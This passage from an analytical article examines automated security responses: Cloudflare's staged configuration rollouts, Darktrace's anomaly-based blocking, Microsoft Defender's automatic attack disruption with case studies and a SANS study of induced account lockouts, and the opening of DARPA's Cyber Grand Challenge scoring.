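In May 2026, after its own deadline, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the program. A new system, Snapstone, releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses the changes if errors rise. Cloudflare says this now applies "in most cases", whereas the plan had covered every configuration change sent to the network. The company also created backup access to 18 important internal services and rehearsed the emergency procedures with more than 200 staff in April.

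Cloudflare also narrowed its promise to fail open. After the December outage it had said that a service with a corrupt file would return to a known good state or let traffic pass without a score. Under the final design, a service keeps using the last configuration that worked if it can. Otherwise it fails open or closed, whichever Cloudflare considers less harmful for that service. Cloudflare chose to have the bot detector fail open, since a few hours of unwanted bots are usually better than an unreachable website.

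The choice is harder for a firewall. If the firewall had failed open in December, customers' websites would have stayed up, but requests would have reached them uninspected just as attackers were trying to exploit the React vulnerability. Cloudflare said that month that some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

Cloudflare has largely kept its promises, but late, according to evidence that comes almost entirely from the company itself. Only another faulty update would really test the new safeguards. Smaller incidents have continued. outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) records a partial outage of the control panel and related interfaces on November 26, 2026, which did not affect cached files or the security features that protect customers' websites.

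## Darktrace and response to unusual behavior

Darktrace, a British security company founded in 2013, sells software that learns what each customer's normal activity looks like and acts when a device or account departs from it, whereas Snort's rules and McAfee's signatures describe attacks. Darktrace originally named the response component Antigena, later renamed it RESPOND, and now calls it Autonomous Response. In August 2026, the company announced the Behavioral Defense Platform, a broader product that applies the same approach to AI agents, and reported nearly 10,000 customers (Darktrace, 2026).

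Darktrace replaces signature detection with anomaly detection and acts on the result. Darktrace's *Machine Learning* (2016) argues for this change on the grounds that rules would need perfect knowledge of all past and future attacks. No defense meets that standard, including Darktrace's, so it is more useful to compare the mistakes each method makes.

Darktrace's *Autonomous Response, Everywhere* (2022) reserves the word "autonomous" for software that fits its response to the behavior it observes, and calls rule-based response "automated". Both kinds are autonomous in the broader sense of acting without case-by-case approval.

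### How the software learns what is normal

Darktrace usually analyzes a copy of the organization's internal traffic, according to the *Darktrace FAQs* from Cyberseer, a company that resells and monitors the product. For each device, the software tracks which servers it contacts, how much data it moves, when it is active, which login credentials it uses and which domain names it looks up. It also groups similar devices, so it can compare a printer with other printers as well as with its own past behavior. The software does this without needing anyone to label past activity as hostile or harmless.

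A single oddity rarely means much, so the software combines many weak signs using Bayesian probability. The simplest version of this method, which is not necessarily Darktrace's, starts with the odds that a device is compromised. It then multiplies them by how much more common each sign is on compromised devices than on healthy ones. Suppose one device in 10,000 is compromised on a given day, and three signs are each 20 times more common on compromised devices:

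odds = 1/10,000 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 0.8, which is a probability of 0.8/1.8 ≈ 44%.

One sign alone would give a probability of 0.2%, and two would give about 4%. This increase depends on the signs occurring independently. If the three always occurred together, the probability would stay at 0.2%.

People still write part of the trigger. Cyberseer describes more than 1,000 "models", each a set of criteria for raising an alert. One looks for connections to Pastebin, a text-sharing site that thieves also use to move data out of a network. It requires an outgoing connection, a site name that contains one of several keywords, and a rarity score of at least 95. The score falls as the organization's staff visit the site more often. A person chose the keywords and the threshold, so the change from written rules to learning is only partial. Expel's *Investigating Darktrace alerts for lateral movement*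 describes Darktrace as completely signatureless, which is true of this model in the sense that it needs no description of a known attack.

Darktrace's 2016 paper also presents graded scores as a solution to the many false positives of rule-based systems. Scores help an analyst decide which alert to read first, but software that acts on its own needs a threshold for acting. Because attacks are rare, many of the events above that threshold may still be harmless.

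### From one blocked connection to quarantine

The current product page from Darktrace lists a short menu of responses. "Pattern of life" is the company's term for learned normal behavior.

| Response | What the device can still do |
|---|---|
| Block matching connections | Everything except connections of the same kind, such as outgoing file transfers on port 21 |
| Enforce the device's pattern of life | Whatever this device normally does |
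| Enforce the group's pattern of life | Whatever similar devices normally do |
| Block all outgoing or all incoming traffic | Communicate only in the other direction |
| Quarantine | Nothing on the network, apart from any exemptions |

In the "automatic" setting, the software chooses the response using information from the alert. For example, if a device uses a shared folder suspiciously, the software may block only the port for file sharing. It can also use another product, such as a firewall or Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, to block an address or isolate the machine.

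Darktrace's *Self-learning AI for the modern network*, an older product page, describes the possible actions as infinite. There are many only because the address, port and duration can vary with each block. Darktrace responds to a much broader range of activity than a Snort rule does, but it still chooses from a fixed set of restrictions.

Customers choose between two modes. In human confirmation mode, the software recommends an action and waits for someone to approve it. In autonomous mode, which Darktrace used to call Active Mode, it acts immediately. Customers can also limit automatic action to certain hours, devices or events, so an office could require approval during the day and let the software act alone at night. Darktrace says many customers start with human confirmation and switch to autonomous mode within weeks. The motoring club AAA Washington says in Darktrace's *Keep the Car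 Running* that it started with human confirmation because it was risk-averse.

The published examples of Darktrace's actions have time limits. Darktrace's *Every Rule Has an Exception* describes a 2017 case in which the software blocked a device's outgoing traffic for 10 minutes. In Darktrace's *Auto-Color Backdoor*, the software held a device to its pattern of life for 30 minutes. The older product page gives blocks of one and three hours as examples. According to Darktrace's *Antigena Endpoint*, customers can set exemptions for quarantined laptops and similar machines, such as for antivirus software or a remote worker's VPN connection to the office.

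An operator can end an action early. Cisco's *Darktrace Network Clear Antigena Action* describes how another security product can do this through Darktrace's interface if the user has the right permissions. The affected employee doesn't need a working connection to get help, but must wait for the time limit if no one with those permissions is available. Operators can also start an action manually and set its length, according to the integration guide in Swimlane's *Darktrace*.

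### A ransomware attack with no approved response

*Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes a ransomware attack on a Darktrace customer whose software was in human confirmation mode. The software raised alerts and recommended actions throughout the attack, which lasted about five days, but nobody approved a recommendation in time for the software to contain anything. The right-hand column lists the responses that Darktrace says its software would have taken in Active Mode.

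| What happened | What Darktrace says would have happened |
|---|---|
| A device downloaded a program from a server that no other device on the network had contacted | A block on that address and port, ending the download |
| The device contacted the same server again | A block on all the device's outgoing traffic |
| It made more than 160,000 failed connections to internal machines | A further, unspecified escalation |
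| After four quiet days, it contacted another rare site, probably for instructions | No particular action mentioned |
| A day later, it used a remote administration tool against 38 machines and placed a malicious file on 28 of them | Enforcement of its pattern of life at 08:03, then a block on all outgoing traffic at 08:43 |
| At least 40 devices took part in encrypting files | Full quarantine of the devices |

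The first block might well have prevented everything that followed, but we can't be sure from this case, because the attackers could, for instance, have tried another server. Heinemeyer does not report how many harmless downloads the software would have blocked in the same week. The later blocks, of one or three hours, would have expired long before the device contacted the attackers again after four quiet days, so somebody would still have had to read the alerts and clean the device.

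The customer also had several days to respond, so this attack is weak evidence that people are too slow to stop ransomware. It is better evidence that approval is useless if nobody is watching. Approval can also fail outside working hours. Darktrace's *To Be XOR Not To Be* describes a customer in human confirmation mode who suffered an infection in the early hours of the morning. In a case from the 2022 paper, an attacker took over an employee's account one weekend and sent more than 200 phishing emails while the software waited for approval.

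*When Reality Diverges from the Playbook* (Kelly, 2026) describes a more recent attack in which the software did act. World Leaks, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it, broke into a healthcare organization, probably through a firewall appliance in mid-October 2025. Darktrace's software blocked suspicious connections, but the blocks expired and the attack continued. The software applied more restrictions as the attack progressed, but the attackers still sent more than 80 gigabytes to a cloud storage service in late December and encrypted data in January 2026. Kelly does not specify which connections the software blocked or for how long.

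Kelly explains that attackers can regain the advantage when temporary measures expire or people respond too slowly. Time limits limit the harm from mistakes, but here the attackers had three months to outlast them.

Darktrace has also published successes. According to the 2022 paper, the software enforced a device's pattern of life at an electronics manufacturer one second after file encryption began, and the attackers encrypted only four files. The software actually took this action, and the case shows that the method can work against new ransomware. It doesn't show how often the method works, because Darktrace decides which cases to publish.

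### When normal behavior is the wrong standard

Darktrace says that holding a device to its usual "pattern of life" interrupts only the malicious activity and lets employees keep working. This is plausible for work the device does regularly, but much less so for legitimate work that is new or rare. If an attacker was already present while the software was learning, it may also treat the attacker's activity as normal.

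Suppose an accountant starts using a new tax service on the day her laptop behaves suspiciously for some other reason. Restricting the laptop to its usual pattern would block the tax service. Darktrace's answer is that its software continuously adapts the baseline, considers what similar devices do, and takes the least aggressive action that will contain the threat. If her colleagues already use the service, the group's pattern would allow it, but that doesn't help the first person in the group to use it. In *The Best Signature Move*, Darktrace says its software would not have blocked addresses that regularly contacted the server under attack, but this does not protect new visitors.

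How much an automated response disrupts legitimate work depends on what triggers it as well as what it does. The first recommendation in Heinemeyer's case followed a download from a server that no other device had contacted. If each of 1,000 employees made one legitimate download of that kind a year, software that blocked them all would wrongly block about four downloads every working day. Each mistake would do little harm, because it would stop only one download. Holding the laptop to its usual pattern for an hour would be more disruptive, and quarantining it would be more disruptive still.

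Faster learning would reduce these errors, but it would also make the software treat a patient attacker's activity as normal sooner. In the World Leaks case, the attackers used a tunnel through Cloudflare's network from about November until January. Darktrace detected the connections, and Kelly does not report that the software ever accepted them as normal. However, a learned baseline could eventually include a channel that stays in use for two months.

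An attacker who was present from the start is harder to detect, because his activity may be part of the first baseline. In this case, Darktrace relies on comparing devices with one another. Cyberseer explains that a compromised device should still stand out from its healthy peers. An account from the company on Cambridge Network describes a newly installed system that immediately found a server making more than 400,000 login attempts. *Self-Learning AI for Zero-Day and N-Day Attack Defense* (Morgan, 2022) describes a device that attackers had compromised before the software was installed. The software still detected the device's later unusual activity.

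Neither example involves an attacker who stayed quiet and kept to one routine. Peer comparison is weaker for a device with few peers, such as a company's only login server, and it fails if the attacker controls most of the group. If the baseline includes the attacker's connection, enforcing the pattern of life leaves that connection open. Blocking all traffic would close it but would also stop legitimate work.

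The claim is least convincing for emergency work. An engineer who restores 40 servers from backup at three in the morning will move large amounts of data and use administration tools on machines she rarely touches. This resembles the spreading stage of the 2019 attack, and it happens too rarely to be part of any baseline. Darktrace's general answer is that customers set limits on the software's actions and can clear a wrong one. A customer could exempt the backup servers in advance, but this carries the same risk as any whitelist. Clearing an action works only if the engineer realizes during the crisis that security software is causing the failures. A short block will expire by itself, but the software may impose another if the unusual work continues.

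Enforcing a pattern of life should therefore disrupt less work than quarantine does, but it can't avoid disrupting some. The disrupted work tends to be unusual, and unusual work is sometimes the most urgent.

### Evidence from outside the company

Good evidence about disruption would come from a test of autonomous mode on working networks that counted the legitimate connections blocked and measured how long people took to restore them. Even sources not published by Darktrace don't provide this. Aite Group (2019), an analyst firm, called Darktrace's approach an intriguing alternative to competing products, but it relied partly on briefings from the company. Cornelius, Fellows and Cox argue in *Anomaly-based threat detection*, a professional journal article, that self-learning detection is far superior to a simpler behavioral method, but they and their co-author all work for Darktrace.

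Customer reviews are more independent, although reviewers are self-selected and rarely measure anything. On PeerSpot, a review site for business software, one user at a financial firm praises Darktrace for handling incidents outside working hours. Others want fewer false positives. One reviewer describes hour-long blocks that staff can extend to full isolation. The reviews confirm that customers let the software act and that it makes mistakes, but they don't include an error rate.

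Darktrace's product pages and published cases do not give the share of its automatic actions that affected legitimate work. The company reports that the software responded to 58% of one US municipality's incidents, saving 4,316 hours of manual work. The hours saved do not establish a net benefit without the number of wrong actions and the time lost to them. The evidence supports the claim that the software can stop some attacks, but does not show whether it does so without significant disruption.

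### How many security teams let AI act alone

Security teams are cautious about this kind of autonomy, according to Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The survey covers more than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries. It gave these descriptions of how much autonomy AI has in the respondent's security operations center (SOC):

| Level | Wording of the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
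| High | "AI can act independently, including taking some remediation actions" | 14% |
| Medium | "AI can take action with human approval" | 70% |
| Low | "AI only recommends, does not act" | 13% |
| None | "AI plays no role in decision-making" | 2% |
| Not sure | "Not sure" | 1% |

The word "some" makes the highest level broad. A team that lets AI isolate laptops at night but requires approval for servers could choose that level, and so could a team that requires no approval for anything.

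The answers also varied by job. Among chief information security officers, 18% chose the highest level, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who work more closely with the alerts. Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate how advanced their defenses are. That may be right, but if the executives and analysts work at different organizations, some of the gap could reflect real differences between those organizations' defenses. In its executive summary, Darktrace does not explain how it recruited the respondents or when it questioned them.

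Of the respondents, 74% said they were limiting AI's autonomy until it could explain its outputs better, yet 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind those outputs. An explanation may not be enough for a manager who has to answer for a mistaken shutdown, but the survey can't confirm that this is why respondents limited AI's autonomy.

The 14% comes from a question about AI in the SOC, so it doesn't measure the share of organizations that use autonomous response. A respondent whose firewall drops packets and whose antivirus quarantines files without approval might not have counted either. Darktrace also reports that 85% of its own customers now use detection and autonomous response together. The two figures are compatible, because Darktrace's customers have chosen a company that specializes in this, and some may still require approval for every action.

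Other surveys also found caution, though their figures differ. SecurityBrief UK reported that Oxford Economics surveyed security chiefs in nine countries in July and August 2025 and found them wary of autonomous decisions. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Kai, which found that 32% of organizations allowed automated remediation without human approval. That is more than twice Darktrace's figure, but Kai asked about managing vulnerabilities, where remediation often means installing a software update. A company may reasonably let software install updates unsupervised and still want a person to decide whether to disconnect an employee.

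## Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption

Automatic attack disruption can cut off computers and accounts during an attack without human approval. It is part of Microsoft Defender, a family of products that monitor computers, user accounts, email and cloud services. Microsoft turns the feature on by default, so companies that run its security suite may already have it, even though many security teams are wary of letting AI act alone.

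Unlike Darktrace, which acts when a device or account departs from its usual behavior, Defender acts on a verdict about a whole incident, a group of related events that several products may have recorded. This makes it a form of extended detection and response (XDR).

### From scattered signals to one incident

According to Microsoft, Defender first joins related signals into a single incident, then identifies the devices and accounts that the attacker controls, and finally restricts them.

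Suppose an employee opens an email attachment, and her laptop starts a scripting tool that few office workers use. Ten minutes later, an administrator's account logs in from that laptop for the first time and begins listing shared folders. The email filter, the laptop's sensor and the account monitor each record one part of this, which could be innocent on its own. Together, the parts look like an intrusion and connect the laptop and both accounts to the same intruder.

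Defender uses several kinds of model to reach the verdict. Graph models represent the links among devices, accounts and files. Boosted decision trees add up many small rules learned from examples. It also uses neural networks and small language models. Microsoft trains and tunes these models on data from its products, threat intelligence and its customers' past incidents.

Many competing products let customers write their own automatic responses, often as a fixed procedure that starts when a particular alert appears. Attack disruption is built in. Unlike Snort users, its customers have no rules of their own to read and correct, so they depend on Microsoft's testing. According to Microsoft, new detectors first run in an audit mode and then reach customers gradually, and its experts keep reviewing the actions that follow. Administrators take the same precautions themselves with new Snort rules.

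Coverage depends on which products the customer has installed. Microsoft explains that if a detector relies on a signal from cloud applications, the customer needs the product that monitors them. Defender also can't contain a device unless the customer has Defender for Endpoint, the product for devices. In October 2023 Microsoft made attack disruption available to customers who had only Defender for Endpoint. This brought it to many more companies, but for these customers it had less evidence to combine.

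### How the list of actions grew

Microsoft introduced attack disruption as a preview in late 2022 and has widened it in steps since then.

| Date | Addition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Containing devices and disabling accounts | Other computers refuse a suspect device's traffic, or an account stops working |
| October 2023 | Containing users | Computers refuse a suspect account even if it is still active |
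| April 2025 | Containing IP addresses | Computers refuse traffic from a device that Defender does not manage or has never discovered |
| April 2025 | Partly containing critical servers | A server loses some network functions but keeps running |
| November 2025 | Predictive shielding (preview) | Defender restricts devices and accounts that the attacker may use next |
| May 2026 | Isolating workstations (preview) | A computer loses its network connection except for its link to the security service |
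| By June 2026 | Acting through Okta and Amazon Web Services (preview) | Defender can respond to an attack on accounts held outside Microsoft's systems |

Analysts originally had to take some of these actions by hand. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that they could isolate Windows computers at the time of the Windows 10 Creators Update, released in 2017, and unmanaged Windows devices from June 2022. In May 2026, the software became able to isolate a computer without an analyst.

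Defender isolates a computer it runs on by cutting off that computer's network connections. Containment is usually for computers that do not run Defender, so the protected computers around them block their traffic instead. A contained computer can still communicate with other unprotected computers.

Defender also has two ways to stop an account. The first is to disable it in the directory that checks logins, which may be Entra ID in the cloud or Active Directory on the company's own servers, called domain controllers. But an attacker who has taken over a domain controller can enable the account again. The second way, containing the user, avoids this weakness, as Microsoft explained when it introduced the action. Defender sends a policy to every protected computer, and each computer enforces it independently. It can refuse logins from the account, block its access to shared files, filter the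 remote commands that attackers commonly use, and end open sessions. This works even against a domain administrator, whose account normally has unlimited access.

On a Sunday evening in June 2023, attackers using the Akira ransomware broke into an industrial engineering company. About half an hour after their activity began, they tried to encrypt computers over the network from a machine without Defender. Defender had already contained the account they were using, so the protected computers blocked the attempt. The attackers tried again that day with other stolen accounts, and Defender blocked those too. In August, at about 4 am on a Friday, attackers reset the password of a medical research lab's default administrator account and began searching the network. Defender contained the account, but the lab's staff still had to end the attackers' sessions on two servers and disable the account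 in Active Directory.

Both attacks came at times when few analysts are at work, and both used machines that Defender did not cover. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (April 2025) describes an attack that shows the same gap in coverage. Defender contained one account after the attacker used it to extract passwords from many computers. The attacker then obtained a domain administrator's account, possibly through unprotected machines, and logged in to a domain controller.

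In April 2025, Microsoft added two defenses against that kind of attack. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) announced that Defender could now block the IP addresses of unmanaged devices and partly contain the servers that a company can't do without. Cutting off a domain controller completely would stop the attacker, but it could also stop everyone else from logging in. Defender therefore identifies the server's role and blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic.

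Microsoft also argues that an alert on a critical server deserves more weight because such servers have less routine activity. The base-rate calculation supports this, but a mistake on a critical server would also do more damage, so Defender should not necessarily act on weaker evidence there.

### Acting on a predicted attack

Predictive shielding goes further than the earlier actions because it restricts devices and accounts that the attacker has not yet used. According to Microsoft, the software combines knowledge of common attack techniques with a map of the customer's network to predict which systems the attacker will try to reach and how. It then blocks the technique the attacker is likely to use next.

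The main hardening actions concern two Windows features, Group Policy and safe mode. Administrators use Group Policy to send settings to many computers at once, so an attacker who controls it can turn off security software or install ransomware on all of them. "GPO hardening" temporarily stops high-risk computers from accepting new policies. Attackers also restart computers in safe mode to escape security software, and "Safeboot hardening" imposes stricter startup settings to prevent this. Defender can also contain accounts on the same basis, but it blocks only new sessions and leaves existing ones open, which is gentler than its usual containment.

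Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a large educational institution with more than 2,000 devices. The attacker tried to use Group Policy to tamper with security controls and to distribute ransomware as a scheduled task. Defender detected the attack before the ransomware spread and hardened 700 devices against new policies. In total it blocked about 97% of the attempted encryption.

This is good evidence that the prediction was useful, since the attacker tried the technique that Defender had blocked. But the 97% covers all of Defender's protection in the incident, so it doesn't measure how much the prediction added. It also counts encryption attempts rather than computers, and about 3% of the attempts were not blocked.

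A wrong prediction is harder to recognize than a wrong verdict. If Defender isolates a healthy laptop, an analyst can examine it and find nothing. If Defender hardens 700 healthy computers and no attack reaches them, the hardening may have worked or it may have been unnecessary. Unnecessary hardening usually does little harm, because employees can keep working without new policies for a while. But if an administrator tries to distribute an emergency repair through Group Policy, the hardened computers may not apply it.

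Operators can at least see what happened. Microsoft labels the alerts involved and shows how many predictive policies Defender applied and how many devices it hardened.

### Time limits, exclusions and reversal

Microsoft says security teams can undo every automatic action. How they undo it, and what happens if they do nothing, depends on the action.

| Action | Limit on its scope | Does it end by itself? |
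|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | Workstations that run Defender and are part of the incident | Yes, after a set period |
| Contain a user | Protected computers, and mainly the protocols that attackers use | Yes, within five days |
| Partly contain a critical server | Particular ports and directions of traffic | No time limit stated |
| Contain an IP address | Traffic between that address and protected computers | No time limit stated |
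| Disable an account | Everything that relies on the directory holding the account | No time limit stated |

Disabling an account is therefore among the broadest of these actions, and it may last until somebody reverses it. The five-day limit on containing a user is also long compared with Darktrace's published blocks of 10 minutes to three hours. A long limit keeps out attackers who are willing to wait, as they did in the World Leaks case, but an employee whom Defender contains by mistake can't rely on the limit and needs an administrator to lift the containment.

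Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* states that only a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra ID, can undo the containment of a user. The same document advises companies to reserve this role for emergencies, so a company that follows the advice will have few people who can release a contained user outside working hours.

Releasing an isolated computer can also fail. The computer must be connected to the security service to receive the release order, and isolation can break that connection if the computer sends all its traffic through a company VPN. Computers behind some web proxies may also fail to recover. Microsoft recommends sending Defender's traffic outside the VPN and offers a script that forcibly releases an unresponsive Windows computer. The script works on only one device and expires after three days. Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines would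 cut them all off, which may be one reason to limit automatic isolation to workstations.

Customers can exclude user accounts, groups of devices and IP addresses from automated responses in advance. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because it weakens protection. To turn off the whole system, a customer must open a support case and explain why. Once it is off, Defender still raises alerts but takes no action.

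Attack disruption acts without approval on device groups set to any of the levels labeled "Semi", including the one that reads "require approval for all folders". Those approvals apply to a different feature, which investigates alerts and cleans up files, though an administrator could reasonably assume they cover attack disruption too. Only the "No automated response" level prevents attack disruption from containing a group's devices.

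A customer's own software can accidentally undo Defender's actions. Some companies run a program that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that such a program could re-enable an account Defender has just disabled, returning it to the attacker. The Entra ID lockouts of April 2025 had a similar cause.

### The QNET case

The most detailed published example of automatic isolation comes from QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. According to Microsoft, a user opened a malicious file that ran mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that attackers often misuse. The program downloaded a second piece of malware from the attacker's server. Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after detecting the attack.

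| Time (UTC) | Event | Seconds since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | The second piece of malware runs, and two detectors flag the activity within the same second | – |
| 09:25:02 | Defender chooses to isolate the computer | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure starts | 14 |
| 09:25:28 | Isolation is complete | 12 |

Microsoft observed no further malicious activity on the computer and no attempt to reach others. The analyst who picked up the case found the computer already isolated and had a record of every action. Isolation is also better for the investigation than unplugging the computer, because it preserves its memory.

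The 128 seconds are counted from detection rather than from the start of the attack. Microsoft's timeline places the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, but its list of the attacker's techniques places it at about 09:23:20, so the attacker may have had between two and 55 minutes on the computer. Microsoft also writes that isolation came before the second piece of malware could establish persistence (a way to survive a restart). But the timeline shows that this malware had been running for the whole 128 seconds and that preparations for persistence had begun earlier. Isolation did not stop the malware from running, but it probably stopped the attack from developing.

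Defender's two minutes is shorter than the 29 minutes the average criminal intruder took to reach a second machine in CrowdStrike's data for 2025, but longer than the 27 seconds the fastest one took. A good analyst watching the screen might have matched Defender. But Defender takes about as long at any hour, and a company with a small security team can't keep an analyst watching at all times.

Whether this was a reflex or a judgment depends on the part of the process. The last 26 seconds were close to a reflex, because Defender ran a prepared procedure that an analyst can also start by pressing a button, and it would have run it on any other workstation.

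The first 102 seconds involved something closer to judgment than a Snort rule, which links one pattern to one response. The software connected the two detections, found that the attack involved a single computer and showed no sign of spreading, and factored in that malicious code was already running there. It then chose isolation over actions such as containing the user, which would have left the code running and in contact with the attacker. Nobody had to specify that exact combination of circumstances in advance.

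But this judgment was narrow. Defender could only select from a short list of actions that Microsoft had designed. It could not create a new one or take into account whether the employee's work that morning was too important to interrupt. The 102-second delay proves little about how much reasoning took place, since some of it may have gone to collecting data or waiting for more signals. The agreement of the two detectors is also weaker evidence than Microsoft's description of them as independent suggests, because both came from Defender and responded to the same activity. A harmless script with the same features might have set off both.

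Defender can sometimes take a milder action earlier in an attack. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a new defense against ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades the user to copy a command and run it. These attacks made up 12.8% of the intrusions Defender observed between June 2025 and June 2026. Defender now checks text copied from web pages and clears malicious commands from the clipboard before the user can paste them. If Defender is wrong, the user loses only the copied text and stays connected to the network.

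### What 99% precision covers

Microsoft says that Defender isolates a device or takes other containment actions only when its verdict has at least 99% precision. At 99%, about 1 in 100 isolations would be wrong. This standard is hard to meet when attacks are rare, although judging whole incidents instead of single events makes it easier.

By the break-even rule for automatic action, 99% precision justifies any action whose mistaken use does less than 99 times the harm that a correct use prevents. Isolating a laptop easily meets this condition. A 99% standard may even be too strict for laptops, since it leaves analysts to handle many attacks that are probable but not nearly certain.

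The figure doesn't measure missed attacks. If Defender acts 1,000 times and is right 990 times, its precision is 99% whether its customers suffered 990 attacks or 9,900. In the second case, it would have missed nine out of ten attacks. Microsoft's overview doesn't include the share of attacks that Defender disrupts.

An average over all customers also gives every error the same weight. Ten mistaken isolations might interrupt the work of ten people at ten companies, or all happen at one company on the same morning after it installs a new administration tool. The average can stay at 99% while one customer with unusual software gets much worse results.

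Microsoft measures precision by counting its detectors' correct and incorrect hits, which it classifies with a combination of machine learning, correlation across its products and expert review. The first two methods resemble those that produced the verdict, so they may repeat its mistakes, and the result depends heavily on how many cases the experts examine. It is also unclear how Microsoft counts a mixed result. If Defender disables 19 accounts that an attacker controls and one that the attacker doesn't, it has correctly detected the attack but has also locked an employee out of an uncompromised account.

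An attack staged to provoke Defender is a harder problem. The activity really is hostile, so the detector is right to flag it, and the response would probably count as a success. An attacker could therefore use a system with a perfect record on this measure to shut down a company.

### An automatic response mistaken for an attack

A SANS Institute research paper by student Marcio Enriquez, published on May 12, 2026, examines the accidental and deliberate disruption that such systems can cause. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes its findings, starting with a real incident from the spring of 2025.

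An employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several of the organization's devices. The analysts saw restrictions appearing on one device after another and thought an attacker was moving through the network. They called in the security leadership for an emergency before they discovered that Defender had imposed the restrictions.

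Defender's verdict was right, and Enriquez credits it with interrupting the threat quickly. The harm came from the analysts' misunderstanding, which a more accurate detector would not have prevented and a precision figure would not reflect.

Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how Defender labels its actions, with a tag on the incident, a notice below the incident's title, and marks on every suspended user and contained device. But an analyst who starts from a failed login or from another company's monitoring tool may not see these labels. Some of Defender's actions also leave traces that resemble an attack. Each time a protected computer refuses a contained user, the refusal appears as an alert. Containing a user on a domain controller changes a Group Policy, and the change spreads to the other domain controllers. Microsoft warns customers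 that their monitoring may report the change. An analyst who knows that ransomware groups tamper with Group Policy could easily mistake such a report for confirmation of an attack.

A company can reduce this risk with little effort by sending notices of automatic actions to the same channel as its most urgent alerts and by teaching analysts to check recent automatic actions before they declare an emergency. Defender can already email notifications about the incidents it disrupts.

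### A test in which Defender disabled every account

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) defines its title as a technique in which an attacker causes a defensive system to shut an organization out of its own network. Attackers could already provoke blocks by forging addresses, but the effect here is larger because Defender can disable accounts that a whole company depends on.

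To test the idea, Enriquez built a small network with 18 user accounts and simulated an attack on it. The network combined local and cloud systems, as many companies' networks do. Defender disabled all 18 accounts in Active Directory, including the local domain administrator's, so nobody could use the domain any more.

Defender did not keep even one administrator account in reserve, at least in this setup, but the result doesn't show how often this could happen at a real company. An attack that involves every account is much easier to simulate with 18 accounts than with 20,000, and a large company would probably have excluded some accounts or kept separate ones for emergencies. An intruder who can imitate an attack across many accounts also has enough access to do other damage, and a ransomware group would normally prefer to stay unnoticed until it has stolen the data.

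The shutdown itself would be useful to some attackers, though, such as a saboteur who may only want to stop the company's work. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that attackers could also use these features to disrupt the accounts that administrators need, delaying the response to an attack. He considers automatic isolation most valuable for organizations with understaffed security teams, but he warned that companies must tune it carefully. Understaffed teams, however, are the least likely to have time for that.

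Enriquez calls for governance controls, safeguards that depend on an account's privileges, and system-wide constraints. A privilege-based safeguard could require approval before Defender disables the last working administrator account. A system-wide constraint could cap the share of accounts that Defender may disable in an hour. With a cap of one quarter, at least 14 of the 18 accounts in the test would have kept working for the first hour.

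Both measures would also help a real attacker. An attacker who controlled all 18 accounts would keep 14 of them under the cap. Exempting administrators is an even bigger problem, because attackers want those accounts most. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that in every successful human-operated ransomware attack it had observed, the attackers had obtained either an account with domain administrator rights or local administrator passwords. A rule that generally spares administrators would therefore remove protection from the accounts where it matters most.

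Microsoft declined to comment on the paper to CSO Online, but a spokesperson said that customers should keep attack disruption on. Opting out "materially increases risk", the spokesperson said, especially in multistage attacks, where a few minutes can make a large difference to the business. The company recommends excluding particular users, devices or addresses where necessary, and points out that customers can reverse automated responses at any time.

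The first part of this reply is persuasive. The 2023 attacks on the engineering company and the medical lab happened at times when a request for approval might have waited hours, and nothing in the paper suggests that companies would be safer without the system. The promise that actions can be reversed is weaker because it assumes someone can still log in with the necessary rights. Enriquez's test left nobody able to do so on the local domain, and Microsoft's reply did not address this.

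A company can prepare for this with the existing exclusions. It could create one or two cloud-only emergency administrator accounts, exclude them from automatic response and never use them for daily work. Their credentials would stay offline, and any login would raise an urgent alert. An attacker who stole such an account would escape Defender's automatic response, but the account would be much harder to steal than one that somebody uses every day.

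In 2026, Microsoft also began letting customers limit what Defender can do on their most sensitive machines. When a company installs Defender on a critical server, it can choose which remote response actions the server will accept, and nobody can change that choice afterwards. Microsoft says this protects against both accidental and malicious disruption. The option applies to actions on machines, so it would not necessarily stop Defender from disabling the accounts of the people who run them.

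## Simulated contests between automated attackers and defenders

Security companies seldom publish how much legitimate work their automatic defenses interrupt. Simulated contests make this easier to measure, because the organizers know which machines the attacker controls and can deduct points when a defender disrupts a healthy one. But the organizers decide how many points to deduct, and that choice largely determines which defender scores highest.

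### The Cyber Grand Challenge

On August 4, 2016, seven computer systems in Las Vegas spent about nine hours attacking one another's software and defending their own, without human help. The US military research agency DARPA organized the contest, called the Cyber Grand Challenge. Mike Walker, the contest's program manager, said it proved that defense at machine speed is possible (DARPA, 2016).

All seven systems received the same unfamiliar programs, which contained deliberate flaws. A system could search for a flaw, use it to attack its rivals' copies, and replace its own copy with a repaired one. As Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain, each program earned a score in every round it was in play, over 96 rounds:

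score = availability × security × evaluation

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Availability | From 0 to 1. It fell if the program failed tests of its normal functions or ran more than about 5% less efficiently than the original. It was 0 in the round when a team installed a repair. |
| Security | 2 if no rival broke into the program in that round, 1 if any did |
| Evaluation | 1 plus the share of rivals whose copies the team broke into |

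The organizers included availability because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure.

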